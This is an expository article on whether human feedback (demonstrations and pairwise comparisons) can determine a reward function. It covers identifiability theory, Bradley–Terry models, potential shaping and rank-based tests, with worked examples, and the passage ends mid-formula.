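# Can identifiability analysis reveal when human feedback fails to determine a reward function?

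## What it means for feedback to determine a reward function

A reward function is a rule that gives each outcome or step a number representing how good a human considers it. Reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error, needs such a rule, but for many tasks nobody can write it down. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of a robot that assists people in a household and a car that drives through a busy city. Researchers therefore try to infer the reward function from human feedback, which here means what people do or what they choose. Statisticians use identifiability analysis to determine whether such evidence could single out one reward function or whether several would fit it equally well.

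Economists who try to infer workers' preferences from their choices between job offers face the same problem, which they call dynamic discrete choice. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that the economists' model is the same as a common one in machine learning under standard assumptions about noise.

### States, actions and returns

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each moment the world is in some state, such as the positions of a robot and the cups in a kitchen. The agent picks an action, and transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the current state and action. The reward function assigns a number to every such step. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, write it as R(s, a, s′), where s is the current state,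 a the action and s′ the next state.

The return is the discounted sum of rewards along a whole course of behaviour, R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps from now adds 7.29 to the return. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

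The setup for language models is usually simpler. The prompt is the state, the whole answer is the action, and the episode ends there, so the return is just the reward for that answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many training methods make this simplification.

### Demonstrations and comparisons

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a person demonstrates a task, and an algorithm searches for a reward function under which that behaviour makes sense. In preference learning, a person makes pairwise comparisons, picking the better of two options each time, and an algorithm infers a reward function from many such choices. Demonstrations require someone who can do the task well, and Kaufmann and colleagues add that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. Comparisons are less demanding to provide, and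 developers of language models use them heavily. Annotators compare pairs of answers, a neural network (the reward model) learns from those choices to score answers, and the developers train the language model towards answers with high scores.

Neither form of feedback contains a reward. A record of demonstrations lists states and actions, and a record of comparisons lists winners and losers. To get from there to numbers, the analyst needs a human model, an assumed rule by which a reward function produces the human's choices or behaviour. For demonstrations, a common assumption is that people usually take good actions and make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. For comparisons, the prevalent choice is the Bradley–Terry model:

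P(A over B) = σ(β(r(A) − r(B)))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and β measures how consistently the person picks the better option. With β = 1, the person picks A 50% of the time when the rewards are equal, 73% when A's reward is higher by 1, and 95% when it is higher by 3. When the options are courses of behaviour rather than single answers, the return replaces r.

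The formula depends only on the gap between the two rewards. Adding 5 to every answer's reward changes no choice probability, so comparisons cannot reveal where the zero of the scale lies, as Liu and colleagues point out. Nor can they reveal its unit, because doubling all rewards and halving β also leaves the probabilities unchanged. Analysts set both by convention, and neither affects which answer to a prompt is best. But actual reward models differ in more than zero and unit. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) compared ten reward models with the same base and preference data, and found that they were not shifted copies of one another.

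### Structural, practical and partial identifiability

A statistical model assigns a probability distribution over possible data to each value of its parameters. The model is identifiable if different parameter values always give different distributions: θ ≠ θ′ implies P_θ ≠ P_θ′. For rewards, the parameter is the reward function and the data are choices or demonstrations. Kang argues that if two reward functions lead to the same distribution of behaviour, no estimation method can tell them apart from the data alone, however rich the data set. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the problem as inverting a function that maps rewards, beliefs about the consequences of actions and a discount factor to behaviour. The analyst wants to recover these inputs from the behaviour, but this is impossible without further restrictions.

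A reward function is structurally identifiable if, given the human model, unlimited and noise-free knowledge of the data distribution would determine it. It is practically identifiable if the finite data in hand determine it to a useful precision. Both terms come from the modelling of biological and engineered systems. Structural identifiability is necessary for practical identifiability but not sufficient. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (2026) lists limited or noisy data and poor experimental design among the reasons why a structurally identifiable parameter may still be estimated poorly.

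Researchers don't agree on how precisely a parameter must be estimated to count as practically identifiable. Wieland, Hauber and colleagues (2021), in *On structural and practical identifiability*, count a combination of model and data as practically identifiable when every parameter has a finite confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data acceptably). That standard is lenient for rewards, because an interval from −40 to 40 for a weight on politeness is finite but too wide to be useful. *An ANOVA Test for Parameter Estimability using Data Cloning* (2013) calls practical identifiability subjective, because it may depend on the question at hand and on the method used to produce the intervals. *A Systematic Computational Framework for Practical Identifiability Analysis in Mathematical Models* (2025) proposes its own definition and says that none is generally accepted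 yet. So a claim that some data "identify" a reward function should state how much error is acceptable and for what purpose.

More informative data may fix a practical failure, but *Observability and Structural Identifiability of Nonlinear Biological Systems* (2018) stresses that a structural failure persists until someone changes the model or what they measure.

Often the data only narrow the reward function to a set with more than one member, which is called partial identifiability. This feasible set contains all the reward functions compatible with the data and the human model. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), for instance, it consists of every reward function under which one player's observed policy is the best reply to the other player's. Skalse and colleagues sort all possible reward functions into groups whose members give identical data, so even unlimited data can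 identify only the group. They also note that knowing the group is enough for someone who only wants the optimal policy, if all the group's members lead to the same one.

### An example: accuracy and length

Suppose that an annotator scores answers by

r = θ₁ × accuracy + θ₂ × length

with both features on a standard scale, and chooses between answers according to the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1. The analyst can measure the features and wants the two weights. Now suppose that in every compared pair the two features differ by the same amount d, so that the more accurate answer is always the longer one, and by an equal margin. The gap in reward is θ₁d + θ₂d, and the formula becomes

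P(A over B) = σ((θ₁ + θ₂)d)

The choices depend only on θ₁ + θ₂, so raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount leaves every probability unchanged. Suppose we learn from unlimited data that the sum is 2. The feasible set is then the whole line θ₁ + θ₂ = 2. Liu and colleagues state the general rule that, for rewards of this linear form, comparisons can identify only the directions of the weights that affect differences in reward.

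Here are four members of the feasible set, with the choices they predict for a pair like those in the data and for a pair unlike any of them:

| θ₁ (accuracy) | θ₂ (length) | Chance of choosing A if it is 0.5 more accurate and 0.5 longer | Chance of choosing A if it is 1 more accurate and 1 shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 73% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 73% | 12% |
| −1 | 3 | 73% | 2% |

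The bottom row describes an annotator who dislikes accuracy and loves length. The pairs in the data can't distinguish this annotator from one who cares only about accuracy.

For the same reason, good predictive fit does not show that the feedback determines the reward function. If an analyst held back a tenth of the pairs and tested the fitted reward function on them, every row of the table would get the same score, because the held-back pairs have the same defect as the rest. Evaluations of real reward models can have a similar problem. Their main measure is accuracy, the share of pairs that a reward model ranks in the right order. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy may mislead when the answers that come up during training differ from those in the benchmark. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward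 model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained with that model.

*Helping or Herding?* (2023) looked at 25 reward models that performed about equally well on data like their training data but diverged on other data. When two reward models built on different pretraining runs each picked the best of sixteen answers, they picked different ones more than half the time. Such disagreement is evidence that training did not fully determine the reward function, but it does not show whether the cause is structural or a shortage of data.

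Agreement between repeated fits is harder to interpret. *Variational autoencoder for inference of nonlinear mixed effect models* (2026) restarts its fitting procedure from random parameter values and treats convergence to the same answer as a sign of practical identifiability. This works only if the starting points are different enough. In *Helping or Herding?*, reward models that shared a pretraining run agreed substantially more than those that did not. In the accuracy-and-length example, a fitting procedure that starts with both weights at zero and repeatedly follows the slope of the likelihood will always change the two weights by equal amounts, so it ends at (1, 1). A hundred such runs would agree perfectly, but the even split between the weights would come entirely from the starting point.

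### Prior, likelihood and posterior

A Bayesian analysis produces a probability distribution over the candidate reward functions instead of a single best fit. It starts with the prior, a distribution that expresses what the analyst finds plausible before seeing the data. The likelihood of a reward function is the probability of the observed choices if that reward function were the true one. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the total is 1, gives the posterior, which is the updated distribution.

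All weights on the line θ₁ + θ₂ = 2 have the same likelihood, so the data cannot change their relative probabilities. If the prior makes (2, 0) three times as probable as (0, 2), the posterior does too, no matter how many pairs are collected.

*Problematic Posteriors*, a chapter in the documentation for the Bayesian inference program Stan, works through a simple case of the same problem, in which two parameters affect the data only through their sum. Under a flat prior, the program's estimates of each parameter reach the thousands and do not converge. With a normal prior on each parameter (mean 0, standard deviation 10), the middle 90% of the posterior runs from −12 to 12 for the first parameter and from about 0 to 0.3 for the sum. The first range is finite because of the prior, though it could be mistaken for a modest finding from the data. Wieland and colleagues warn that informative priors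 can mask a structural failure like this, and would use them only where they rest on actual prior knowledge.

### When a few pairs separate the features

Now suppose that in 1% of the pairs, the more accurate answer is shorter by an equal margin. Choices in those pairs depend on θ₁ − θ₂, which together with θ₁ + θ₂ from the other pairs determines both weights, so the reward function is now structurally identifiable. Only the answers people compared have changed, while the human model and the form of the reward are the same as before.

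In practice the analyst is not much better off. Only ten of the 1,000 pairs carry information about how the annotator trades accuracy against length, and Bradley–Terry choices are noisy. An estimate's error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of observations, so the error in θ₁ − θ₂ will be something like ten times as large as the error in θ₁ + θ₂. According to Stan's chapter, predictors that almost move together cause problems in regression generally, similar to those caused by predictors that move together exactly.

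This problem at least has a routine fix, which is to collect more comparisons. A sample of 100,000 pairs from the same source would contain about a thousand informative ones, whereas 100,000 pairs from the original data set would contain none. Asking specifically for more comparisons between short accurate answers and long inaccurate ones would cost even less.

### Three questions to keep apart

Before trusting an inferred reward function, an analyst has to ask separately whether any amount of this kind of data could determine it, whether the available data do, and whether the human model is right. No amount of the original accuracy-and-length data could determine the reward function, which a line of algebra shows before any choices are collected. In the version with 1% separating pairs, enough data would determine it, but 1,000 pairs do not. Neither result shows whether the annotator's choices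 actually follow the Bradley–Terry model.

Suppose the annotator wants accurate answers but cannot check the facts, and so goes by length because long answers look thorough. The human model used for inference is then misspecified, because it differs from how the human chooses. With enough mixed pairs, the posterior would concentrate on a large θ₂ and a θ₁ near zero. Those weights would describe the annotator's choices well without reflecting what the annotator wants, and more data from the same annotator would only tighten the posterior around them. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats partial identifiability and misspecification separately. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) challenges another common assumption, that the human's behavior stays fixed over time, which is false of anyone still learning the task.

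The answer to the structural question depends on the human model. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) examined the standard assumption that people compare two stretches of behaviour by the sum of the rewards in each. Under that assumption, adding a constant to the reward of every step doesn't change any choice between equally long stretches. But in a task that ends when the agent reaches a goal, the constant can change which behaviour is optimal. A reward of −1 per step makes it best to finish quickly, while +1 per step makes it best to delay finishing for as long as possible. Under a different human model, the same comparisons might distinguish these two rewards. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* lists failing to repeat the analysis after changing the model or the measurements as a common mistake in its field.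 Anyone who swaps one human model for another also has to repeat the analysis.

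## Proofs of what unlimited feedback can and cannot fix

In the accuracy-and-length example, a line of algebra showed that the original pairs could reveal only the sum of the two weights. Researchers have done similar algebra for whole classes of feedback. They assume that the human model is right and that the analyst has unlimited data of one kind, such as demonstrations by a perfect planner or noisy choices between episodes. Then they work out which reward functions remain in the feasible set.

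### A constant reward fits any behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the analyst sees the complete policy of someone who always acts optimally, and they described every reward function that could explain that policy. These always include functions that give every state the same reward, which are useless as explanations because every course of behaviour then has the same return and is therefore optimal. For example, with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 per step forever, the return is 10 whatever the person does.

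Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the full condition. Let R be the list of rewards for the states, P_π the table of transition probabilities when the person follows the observed policy π, and P_a the same table when they take action a everywhere. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

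where I is the identity matrix. The part (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the return that the person can expect from each state by following π. Multiplying that list by P_π or P_a gives the expected value of wherever the person goes next. The condition therefore means that no action leads, on average, to better places than the one the person chose. When R is constant, all places are equally good, the left side is zero, and the condition holds for any policy.

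For example, suppose a person in a house with three rooms can go to any room at each step and always goes to the kitchen. Every room offers the same moves, so the condition requires only that the kitchen's reward be at least as high as the hall's and the bedroom's. Rewards for the kitchen, hall and bedroom of (2, 1, 0), (2, 0, 1), (100, −3, −3) and (5, 5, 5) all satisfy it.

Amin and Singh separate the causes of this ambiguity. No set of demonstrations can rule out a constant reward. Demonstrations also can't reveal the reward's units, because adding a constant to every state's reward, or multiplying all rewards by a positive number, leaves optimal behaviour the same in every environment they consider. They regard this ambiguity about units as superficial, like the choice between dollars and cents. But whether the person prefers the hall to the bedroom is a real fact about them, and their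 behaviour in this house can't reveal it because they never have to choose a second-best room.

Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward function that separates the observed policy from other policies by the widest margin. In the house, such a rule gives the hall and the bedroom the same low reward, though nothing the person did suggests they like the two equally.

### Feedback as a function of the reward

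Skalse and colleagues extended the analysis from optimal behaviour to many other kinds of feedback. They treat a data source as a function f that takes a reward function R and returns f(R), everything an analyst could learn from that source with unlimited data. For demonstrations, f(R) might be a policy, and for comparisons it might be the probability of each choice in every possible pair. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ are indistinguishable when f(R₁) = f(R₂).

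The problem is then to find every change to a reward function that leaves f(R) the same. A trivial example is changing the reward for a step that cannot happen, or that starts from a state the person can never reach, because that reward has no effect on what the analyst sees. Two other changes, potential shaping and S′-redistribution, matter more.

### Potential shaping

To shape a reward function, pick a number Φ(s) for every state, with Φ = 0 wherever an episode ends, and replace the reward of each step by

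R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that adding a potential-based shaping term to the reward never changes which policies are optimal. Without further assumptions about the environment, the only other change with this guarantee is multiplying all rewards by a positive number.

Consider an episode with two steps, from a start state to a middle state and from there to the end. The rewards are 1 and then 0, and γ = 0.9. Let Φ be 10 at the middle state and 0 at the other two:

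- First step: 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 10
- Second step: 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10

The original return is 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, and the new one is 10 + 0.9 × (−10) = 1. The returns are equal because shaping adds 9 to the first reward and subtracts 10 from the second, which discounting reduces to 9.

The same cancellation happens over any stretch of behaviour. If the stretch has n steps and runs from state s₀ to state sₙ, its return changes from G to

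G′ = G + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of the intermediate states cancel. Over a whole episode, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) also vanishes, either because Φ is zero at the end or because discounting shrinks it to zero, so only −Φ(s₀) remains.

If the analyst considers a reward of −10 for an innocent second step absurd and rules out negative rewards, Φ at the middle state must lie between −1.11 and 0. The rewards for the first and second steps are then 1 and 0 if Φ is 0, or 0 and 1.11 if Φ is −1.11. So the analyst still can't tell whether the person values the first step or the second.

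Adding a constant to every step's reward is also a form of shaping if the task never ends. With γ = 0.9 and Φ = −10 in every state, each step gains 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1. This is not allowed in a task that ends, because Φ has to be zero in the final state. That is why a reward of +1 per step instead of −1 could change the best behaviour in a task that ends at a goal.

### S′-redistribution

Many actions have uncertain results. Suppose that a robot carries a full tray across a room, arrives safely 80% of the time, and spills the drinks 20% of the time. If the reward is 10 for arriving and −20 for spilling, the expected reward of carrying the tray is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4. It is also 4 if arriving gives 5 and spilling gives 0, or if arriving gives 0 and spilling gives 20. Moving reward between the possible next states of an action, while keeping its expected reward the same, is S′-redistribution.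 Formally, R₁ and R₂ differ in this way when

E[R₁(s, a, S′)] = E[R₂(s, a, S′)]

for every state s and action a, where the average runs over the next state S′.

Someone deciding whether to carry the tray can weigh only the average reward over spilling and not spilling, so we cannot tell from their decisions whether they hate spills or love them. The difference matters once the robot moves to a room with a different chance of spilling.

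Earlier proofs overlooked this ambiguity because they let the reward depend only on the state, or only on the state and the action. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lists this among its differences from previous work. Giving "carry the tray" a single number removes S′-redistribution, but only by assuming that the person doesn't care how the carrying turns out. Similarly, because expected return is an average, feedback based on it can reveal only the average reward for a step whose reward is random.

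### What demonstrations reveal

For an optimal demonstrator, Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited demonstrations reveal which actions are best in each state and nothing else. A reward function R′ fits exactly when there is some function Ψ of the state such that, for every state s and action a,

E[R′(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality for the actions that the person takes and for no others. Here Ψ(s) is the return from acting optimally under R′. The condition doubles as a recipe for false explanations. Write down any Ψ at all, give the demonstrated actions the expected rewards that make the two sides equal, and give all other actions less, by as much or as little as you like.

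A constant reward usually fails this condition, though it always satisfied Ng and Russell's, because this condition also assumes that the person takes every optimal action at least some of the time. Under that assumption, if someone never enters the bedroom, entering it must be worse for them than what they do instead. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may be demanding. A commuter who is indifferent between two routes may still take the same one every day, and an analyst who relied on the assumption would wrongly infer that the commuter prefers that route.

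Demonstrators who make mistakes reveal more. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses each action with a probability proportional to

exp(β × A(s, a))

where the advantage A(s, a) is the return from taking action a and acting optimally afterwards, minus the return from acting optimally all along. Give the person in the three-room house rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for entering the kitchen, the hall and the bedroom. The advantages of going there are 0, −1 and −2. With β = 1, the person goes to the kitchen 67% of the time, to the hall 24% and to the bedroom 9%. If they liked the bedroom better than the hall, the last two percentages would trade places. An optimal person with either set of tastes would simply be in the kitchen.

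Suppose we know β and have measured these probabilities exactly. The logarithm of the ratio between two of them, divided by β, is the difference between the two advantages, so we can recover every advantage. But we cannot recover the reward, because shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by the same Φ(s), which preserves the differences between actions, and S′-redistribution does not change the expected reward of any action.

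Skalse and colleagues prove that no further ambiguity remains. Take two reward functions with the same advantages. In each state, their action values differ by the same amount for every action, so we can shape the first reward function to make its action values match the second's. An action's expected reward is its value minus the discounted value of what follows, so the expected rewards then match too. Any remaining difference must be S′-redistribution.

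They prove the same result for the maximum-causal-entropy model, in which the person maximises the return plus a bonus for unpredictable behaviour. The two models give different probabilities in general, but they have the same feasible set of reward functions.

These results assume that the analyst knows the person's policy in every state, but recordings of behaviour show only the states the person visits. A noisy demonstrator will eventually visit every reachable state, so the recordings will omit only unreachable ones. An optimal demonstrator may never visit most reachable states. The rewards in those unvisited states are then almost unconstrained, except that they can't make going there better than what the demonstrator did.

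### What comparisons reveal

Under the Bradley–Terry model applied to returns, comparisons can in principle reveal everything. The proof uses a peculiar question, in which the person chooses between a single step and nothing at all, meaning a stretch of behaviour with no steps and hence a return of 0. If they choose the step with probability P, its reward is

R(s, a, s′) = (1/β) × log(P / (1 − P))

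With β = 1, a step that wins 73% of the time has a reward of 1. Repeating the question for every possible step recovers the whole reward function. The result requires the person to compare stretches of every length, including zero, because adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change choices between equally long stretches. Skalse and colleagues leave open exactly what comparisons reveal when length is limited.

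Comparisons of full episodes reveal less. The choice probabilities show how far each episode's return lies above or below that of a reference episode, which determines all returns up to a common constant. Shaping with the same Φ at every start state shifts all returns by a common constant, so these comparisons cannot rule it out. In the two-step example, the return is 1 whether the rewards are 1 and 0 or 10 and −10, so comparing full episodes cannot distinguish the two cases. But if the person chooses between the second step alone and nothing, with β = 1, they take the step half of the time in the first case and about once in 22,000 times in the second.

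Comparisons between episodes with different start states reveal shaping if Φ differs between those states. For example, if Φ is 0 at one start state and 5 at another, shaping lowers every return from the second by 5.

Asking annotators for numbers instead of choices would hardly help. Even if they stated the exact return of every full episode, the analyst would gain only the constant common to all returns, and still could not detect shaping with Φ = 0 at the start states.

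Comparisons of full episodes do resolve the ambiguity about the tray, because the annotator sees whether there was a spill and their choices reveal which outcome they prefer. Such comparisons therefore leave open fewer reward functions than recordings of noisy demonstrations do. Adding noisy demonstrations from the same environment to a complete set of comparisons would not narrow the feasible set, because the demonstrations also miss every change to the reward function that the comparisons miss.

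Here are the main results, with β known wherever the choices are noisy:

| Unlimited data of this kind | Changes to the reward function that go unnoticed | Can the data tell rewards of 1, 0 from 10, −10? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrations | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | No |
| Boltzmann-rational or maximum-causal-entropy demonstrations | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | No |
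| Noisy comparisons of stretches of any length | None, except for impossible steps | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of full episodes | Shaping with the same Φ at all start states, and changes to unreachable steps | No |
| Noiseless comparisons of stretches of any length | Always scaling and changes to impossible steps; in some environments much more | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of full episodes | At least scaling, shaping with the same Φ at all start states, and changes to unreachable steps | No |

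### Why noisy choices reveal more than noiseless ones

People who make mistakes are more informative than people who don't. Suppose someone picks one of three prizes, with rewards of 1, 2 and 3, and the episode ends. If they always pick the better of any two, their choices reveal the order of the prizes and that all three are better than nothing. Rewards of 1, 2 and 1,000 would produce the same choices, so the choices don't reveal how much better the third prize is.

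Now suppose the person follows the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1. They pick the third prize over the second 73% of the time if its reward is 3, and practically always if its reward is 1,000. The rate of mistakes therefore shows how much better one option is than another, which can't be learned from a person who never makes mistakes.

How much of the reward function noiseless choices can determine depends on the environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that scaling the rewards always goes unnoticed. They also prove that when people compare stretches of any length, a change can go unnoticed only if it preserves the order of the steps' rewards and which of them are zero, ignoring impossible steps. In the prize example, every change of that kind goes unnoticed. In other environments, the person can repeat actions, so their choices can determine more. Suppose that one action gives 1, another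 gives 1.9, and γ = 0.9. Doing the lesser action twice gives 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, so the person is indifferent between doing it twice and doing the better one once. That tie fixes the ratio of the two rewards, leaving only the scale undetermined. Without an exact tie, such comparisons still put bounds on the ratio. For full episodes, Skalse and colleagues list changes that always go unnoticed, and add that in some environments there are others.

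Choices between gambles can also reveal strength of preference, even if the person makes no mistakes. For example, the person could choose between the second prize for certain and a gamble that gives the third prize with probability p and otherwise nothing. If the rewards are 2 and 3, the person is indifferent when p = 2/3. If they are 2 and 1,000, the person is indifferent when p = 0.002. Skalse and colleagues use a theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern to show that a complete set of such choices determines the returns of all full episodes up to an added constant and a positive multiple. The step rewards are then determined up to positive scaling and the same shaping as in comparisons of full episodes.

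What noisy choices reveal depends on the exact form of the noise. If a person picked the worse option 10% of the time, no matter how much worse it was, the analyst could learn the order of their preferences but not the strength.

Less drastic changes matter too. Suppose one option beats another 73.1% of the time in one pair and 99.9% of the time in a second pair. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap in reward is about seven times as large in the second pair. If the errors in the person's judgement instead follow a normal distribution, another common assumption, the gap is only about five times as large.

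In principle, the choices themselves could show which form of noise is right. If A beats B 73.1% of the time and B beats C equally often, A should beat C 88.1% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model and 89.1% under normal errors. But reliably detecting a difference of one percentage point would take several thousand choices between A and C, and even then the person might follow some third rule.

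Large differences in reward are hard to measure even when the choice model has the right form. A step with a reward of 10 loses to a reward of 0 about once in 22,000 choices. An analyst with a thousand such choices would most likely see no losses, and so could not tell a reward of 10 from a reward of 20.

### Reward scale and noise are known only as a product

Recovering R from choice probabilities requires knowing β, which the analyst does not know. Doubling all rewards and halving β leaves every choice probability unchanged, so the data determine only the product βR.

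This is a minor problem with a single person and a constant β because, as Xing (2026) points out in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, a common multiplier only rescales the reward. It is a bigger problem when an analyst compares people. If one annotator's preferences look twice as strong as another's, that annotator may care twice as much or may just read more carefully. In a data set of perceptual judgements, Xing found that the counterpart of β varied sixfold between evaluators.

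The multiplier may also vary between questions for the same person. Xing argues that some differences matter a great deal but are hard to notice. A fluent answer with a subtle error may beat a correct answer about half the time because few annotators spot the error. A Bradley–Terry analysis will then score the two answers as about equally good. A small gap that people see clearly and a large gap they barely see produce the same choices, so no number of further choices on that question can separate them.

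This can even reverse the inferred order. Here is a version of an example from Xing's paper, with numbers worked out for the purpose. Three answers A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The difference between B and C is easy to see, while the others are hard to see:

| Pair | Gap in reward | β for this pair | Chance that the better answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| B and C | 1 | 0.5 | 62.2% |
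| A and C | 2 | 0.05 | 52.5% |

The better answer wins most of the time in every pair. But if each pair comes up equally often, B wins more often overall than A because it beats C so often. When pairs are equally common, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their total wins, so it puts B above A, and more data would make the analyst more certain of that wrong order.

Xing also gives a test for this problem. The log-odds of a choice with probability P are log(P / (1 − P)). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C must equal those of A over C. In the table, the first two are 0.1 and 0.5, which add up to 0.6, but the third is 0.1. Xing proves that some reward function can reproduce a connected set of choice probabilities if and only if the log-odds add up in this way around every loop of comparisons.

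When Xing applied the test to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models, the log-odds deviated from adding up by more than chance would explain. Varying attention would have that effect, but so would a mixture of voters with different tastes. Passing the test wouldn't prove the fitted reward is correct either, because votes that consistently favored familiar formats would pass, and the analyst would count that preference as part of the reward.

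### What the proofs assume

Skalse and colleagues assume unlimited data, so the analyst knows every choice probability exactly. They also assume a finite environment that the analyst already understands, including its transition probabilities and the discount factor. Finally, they assume that the person follows the human model exactly, which they concede is unlikely.

The negative results still apply when data are scarce, but the positive ones may not. If unlimited comparisons of full episodes cannot distinguish rewards of 1 and 0 from rewards of 10 and −10, a thousand comparisons can't either. The positive results establish only structural identifiability, which assumes unlimited feedback. The negative results still depend on the human model, since the hall and the bedroom were indistinguishable only because the person never made a mistake. They also depend on which reward functions the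 analyst considers. If the reward must be a weighted sum of a few known features, for instance, shaping may be ruled out because the shaped reward function may not be such a sum.

Coverage is the hardest condition to meet. In an environment with four actions and episodes of 20 steps, there are about a trillion possible sequences of actions, and the theorem on full episodes assumes that people compare all the episodes many times over. Fewer comparisons may be enough, since all the returns are built from a limited number of step rewards, but it matters which comparisons people make. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning the strength of preferences, restates the classical result for the Bradley–Terry model with a fixed set of items. The fitted rewards are unique up to a constant if the comparisons are strongly connected, which means that a chain of wins leads from every item to every other.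 An item that has won all its comparisons breaks this condition, and no finite reward fits it best, because raising its reward always improves the fit.

With unlimited data every item wins sometimes, so a chain of comparisons linking all the items is enough to determine their relative rewards. Feedback on language models often lacks such a chain. Annotators typically compare two answers to the same prompt, so the rewards for each prompt may include a different unknown constant. If they compare poems only with poems and computer programs only with computer programs, their choices do not show whether a good poem is better than a mediocre program. A reward model will still score both on one scale. According to *ResponseRank*, such scores can be meaningfully compared only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect.

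## Tests for a given environment or data set, and the data that would repair a failure

The theorems on comparisons assume that people compare every possible pair. An analyst with a particular data set or environment can check identifiability more directly, often by computing the rank of a matrix. The same computation shows which further data would repair a failure.

### The null space of a set of comparisons

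Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights θ. Each row of a matrix X contains the features of answer A minus those of answer B for one compared pair. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of choosing A over B are βXθ. Two lists of weights therefore predict the same choices exactly when their difference lies in the null space of X, the set of vectors v with Xv = 0.

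The rank of X is the number of independent directions among its rows, and the dimension of the null space is the number of weights minus the rank. In the accuracy-and-length example, every row is (d, d), so the rank is 1 and the null space consists of the multiples of (1, −1), which raise one weight and lower the other equally. Adding one row (d, −d) raises the rank to 2. A feature that always has the same value for both answers, such as the difficulty of the prompt, produces a column of zeros, so comparisons between answers to the same prompt can't determine its weight.

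An analyst may not need every weight. The data determine the gap in reward between two new answers exactly when the difference in their features is a linear combination of the rows of X. In the original example, (0.5, 0.5) is such a combination but (1, −1) is not, so the four candidate annotators agreed about the first pair and disagreed about the second. An analyst can repair the failure by collecting comparisons whose feature differences lie outside the span of the existing rows. If the null space has five dimensions, determining every weight takes at least five such comparisons.

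### Why small singular values are a different problem

The singular values of X measure how much the compared pairs vary in each direction, and the rank is the number of singular values above zero. For the earlier set of 1,000 pairs, ten of which separate accuracy from length, with d = 1, the singular values are 44.5 in the direction (1, 1) and 4.5 in the direction (1, −1). If β = 1 and the choices are fairly even, the standard error in a direction is about 2 divided by its singular value, which explains the tenfold difference in precision.

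A hundred times as much data from the same source would raise a singular value of 4.5 to 45 but leave a singular value of 0 unchanged. The failure is therefore practical when a singular value is small but nonzero, and structural when it is zero.

Measurement error makes this distinction harder to draw. If the analyst measures length with small random errors, the second singular value will be slightly above zero even when accuracy and true length always move together. The annotator never responded to those errors, so the extra variation contains no information about the annotator's preferences. A singular value is evidence of identifiability only if it is clearly larger than measurement error could produce. Singular values also depend on the features' units, so the analyst should standardize the features before computing them.

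### Connected comparisons

If each item has its own score instead of features, every row of X contains a 1 for one item, a −1 for the other, and zeros elsewhere. The items form a graph in which a line connects any two that someone has compared. Adding the same constant to every score in a connected group leaves the differences between compared items unchanged, so the null space of X has one dimension per group. For example, if two poems are compared only with each other, and two programs only with each other, there are four scores but X has rank 2. Adding one comparison between a poem and a program raises the rank to 3, and only a constant shared by all four scores remains undetermined.

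*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) states that a global ranking requires a connected comparison graph. The graph can be sparse. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) cites a procedure that needs on the order of N log³N comparisons for N items, while the number of possible pairs grows as N².

A single linking comparison gives the right rank, but not the strong connection that a finite estimate requires. *Grouped sparse paired comparisons in the Bradley-Terry model* (2011) treats strong connection as a property of a graph with an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison, so an ordinary graph search can check for it.

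### Two demonstrators with the same reward function

Demonstrations are harder to analyse because each action reflects both its immediate reward and the value of where it leads. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out when a second demonstrator can separate the two. They assume the maximum-causal-entropy model and take λ, the weight on its bonus for unpredictable behaviour, as known. The reward is then

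r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(S′)]

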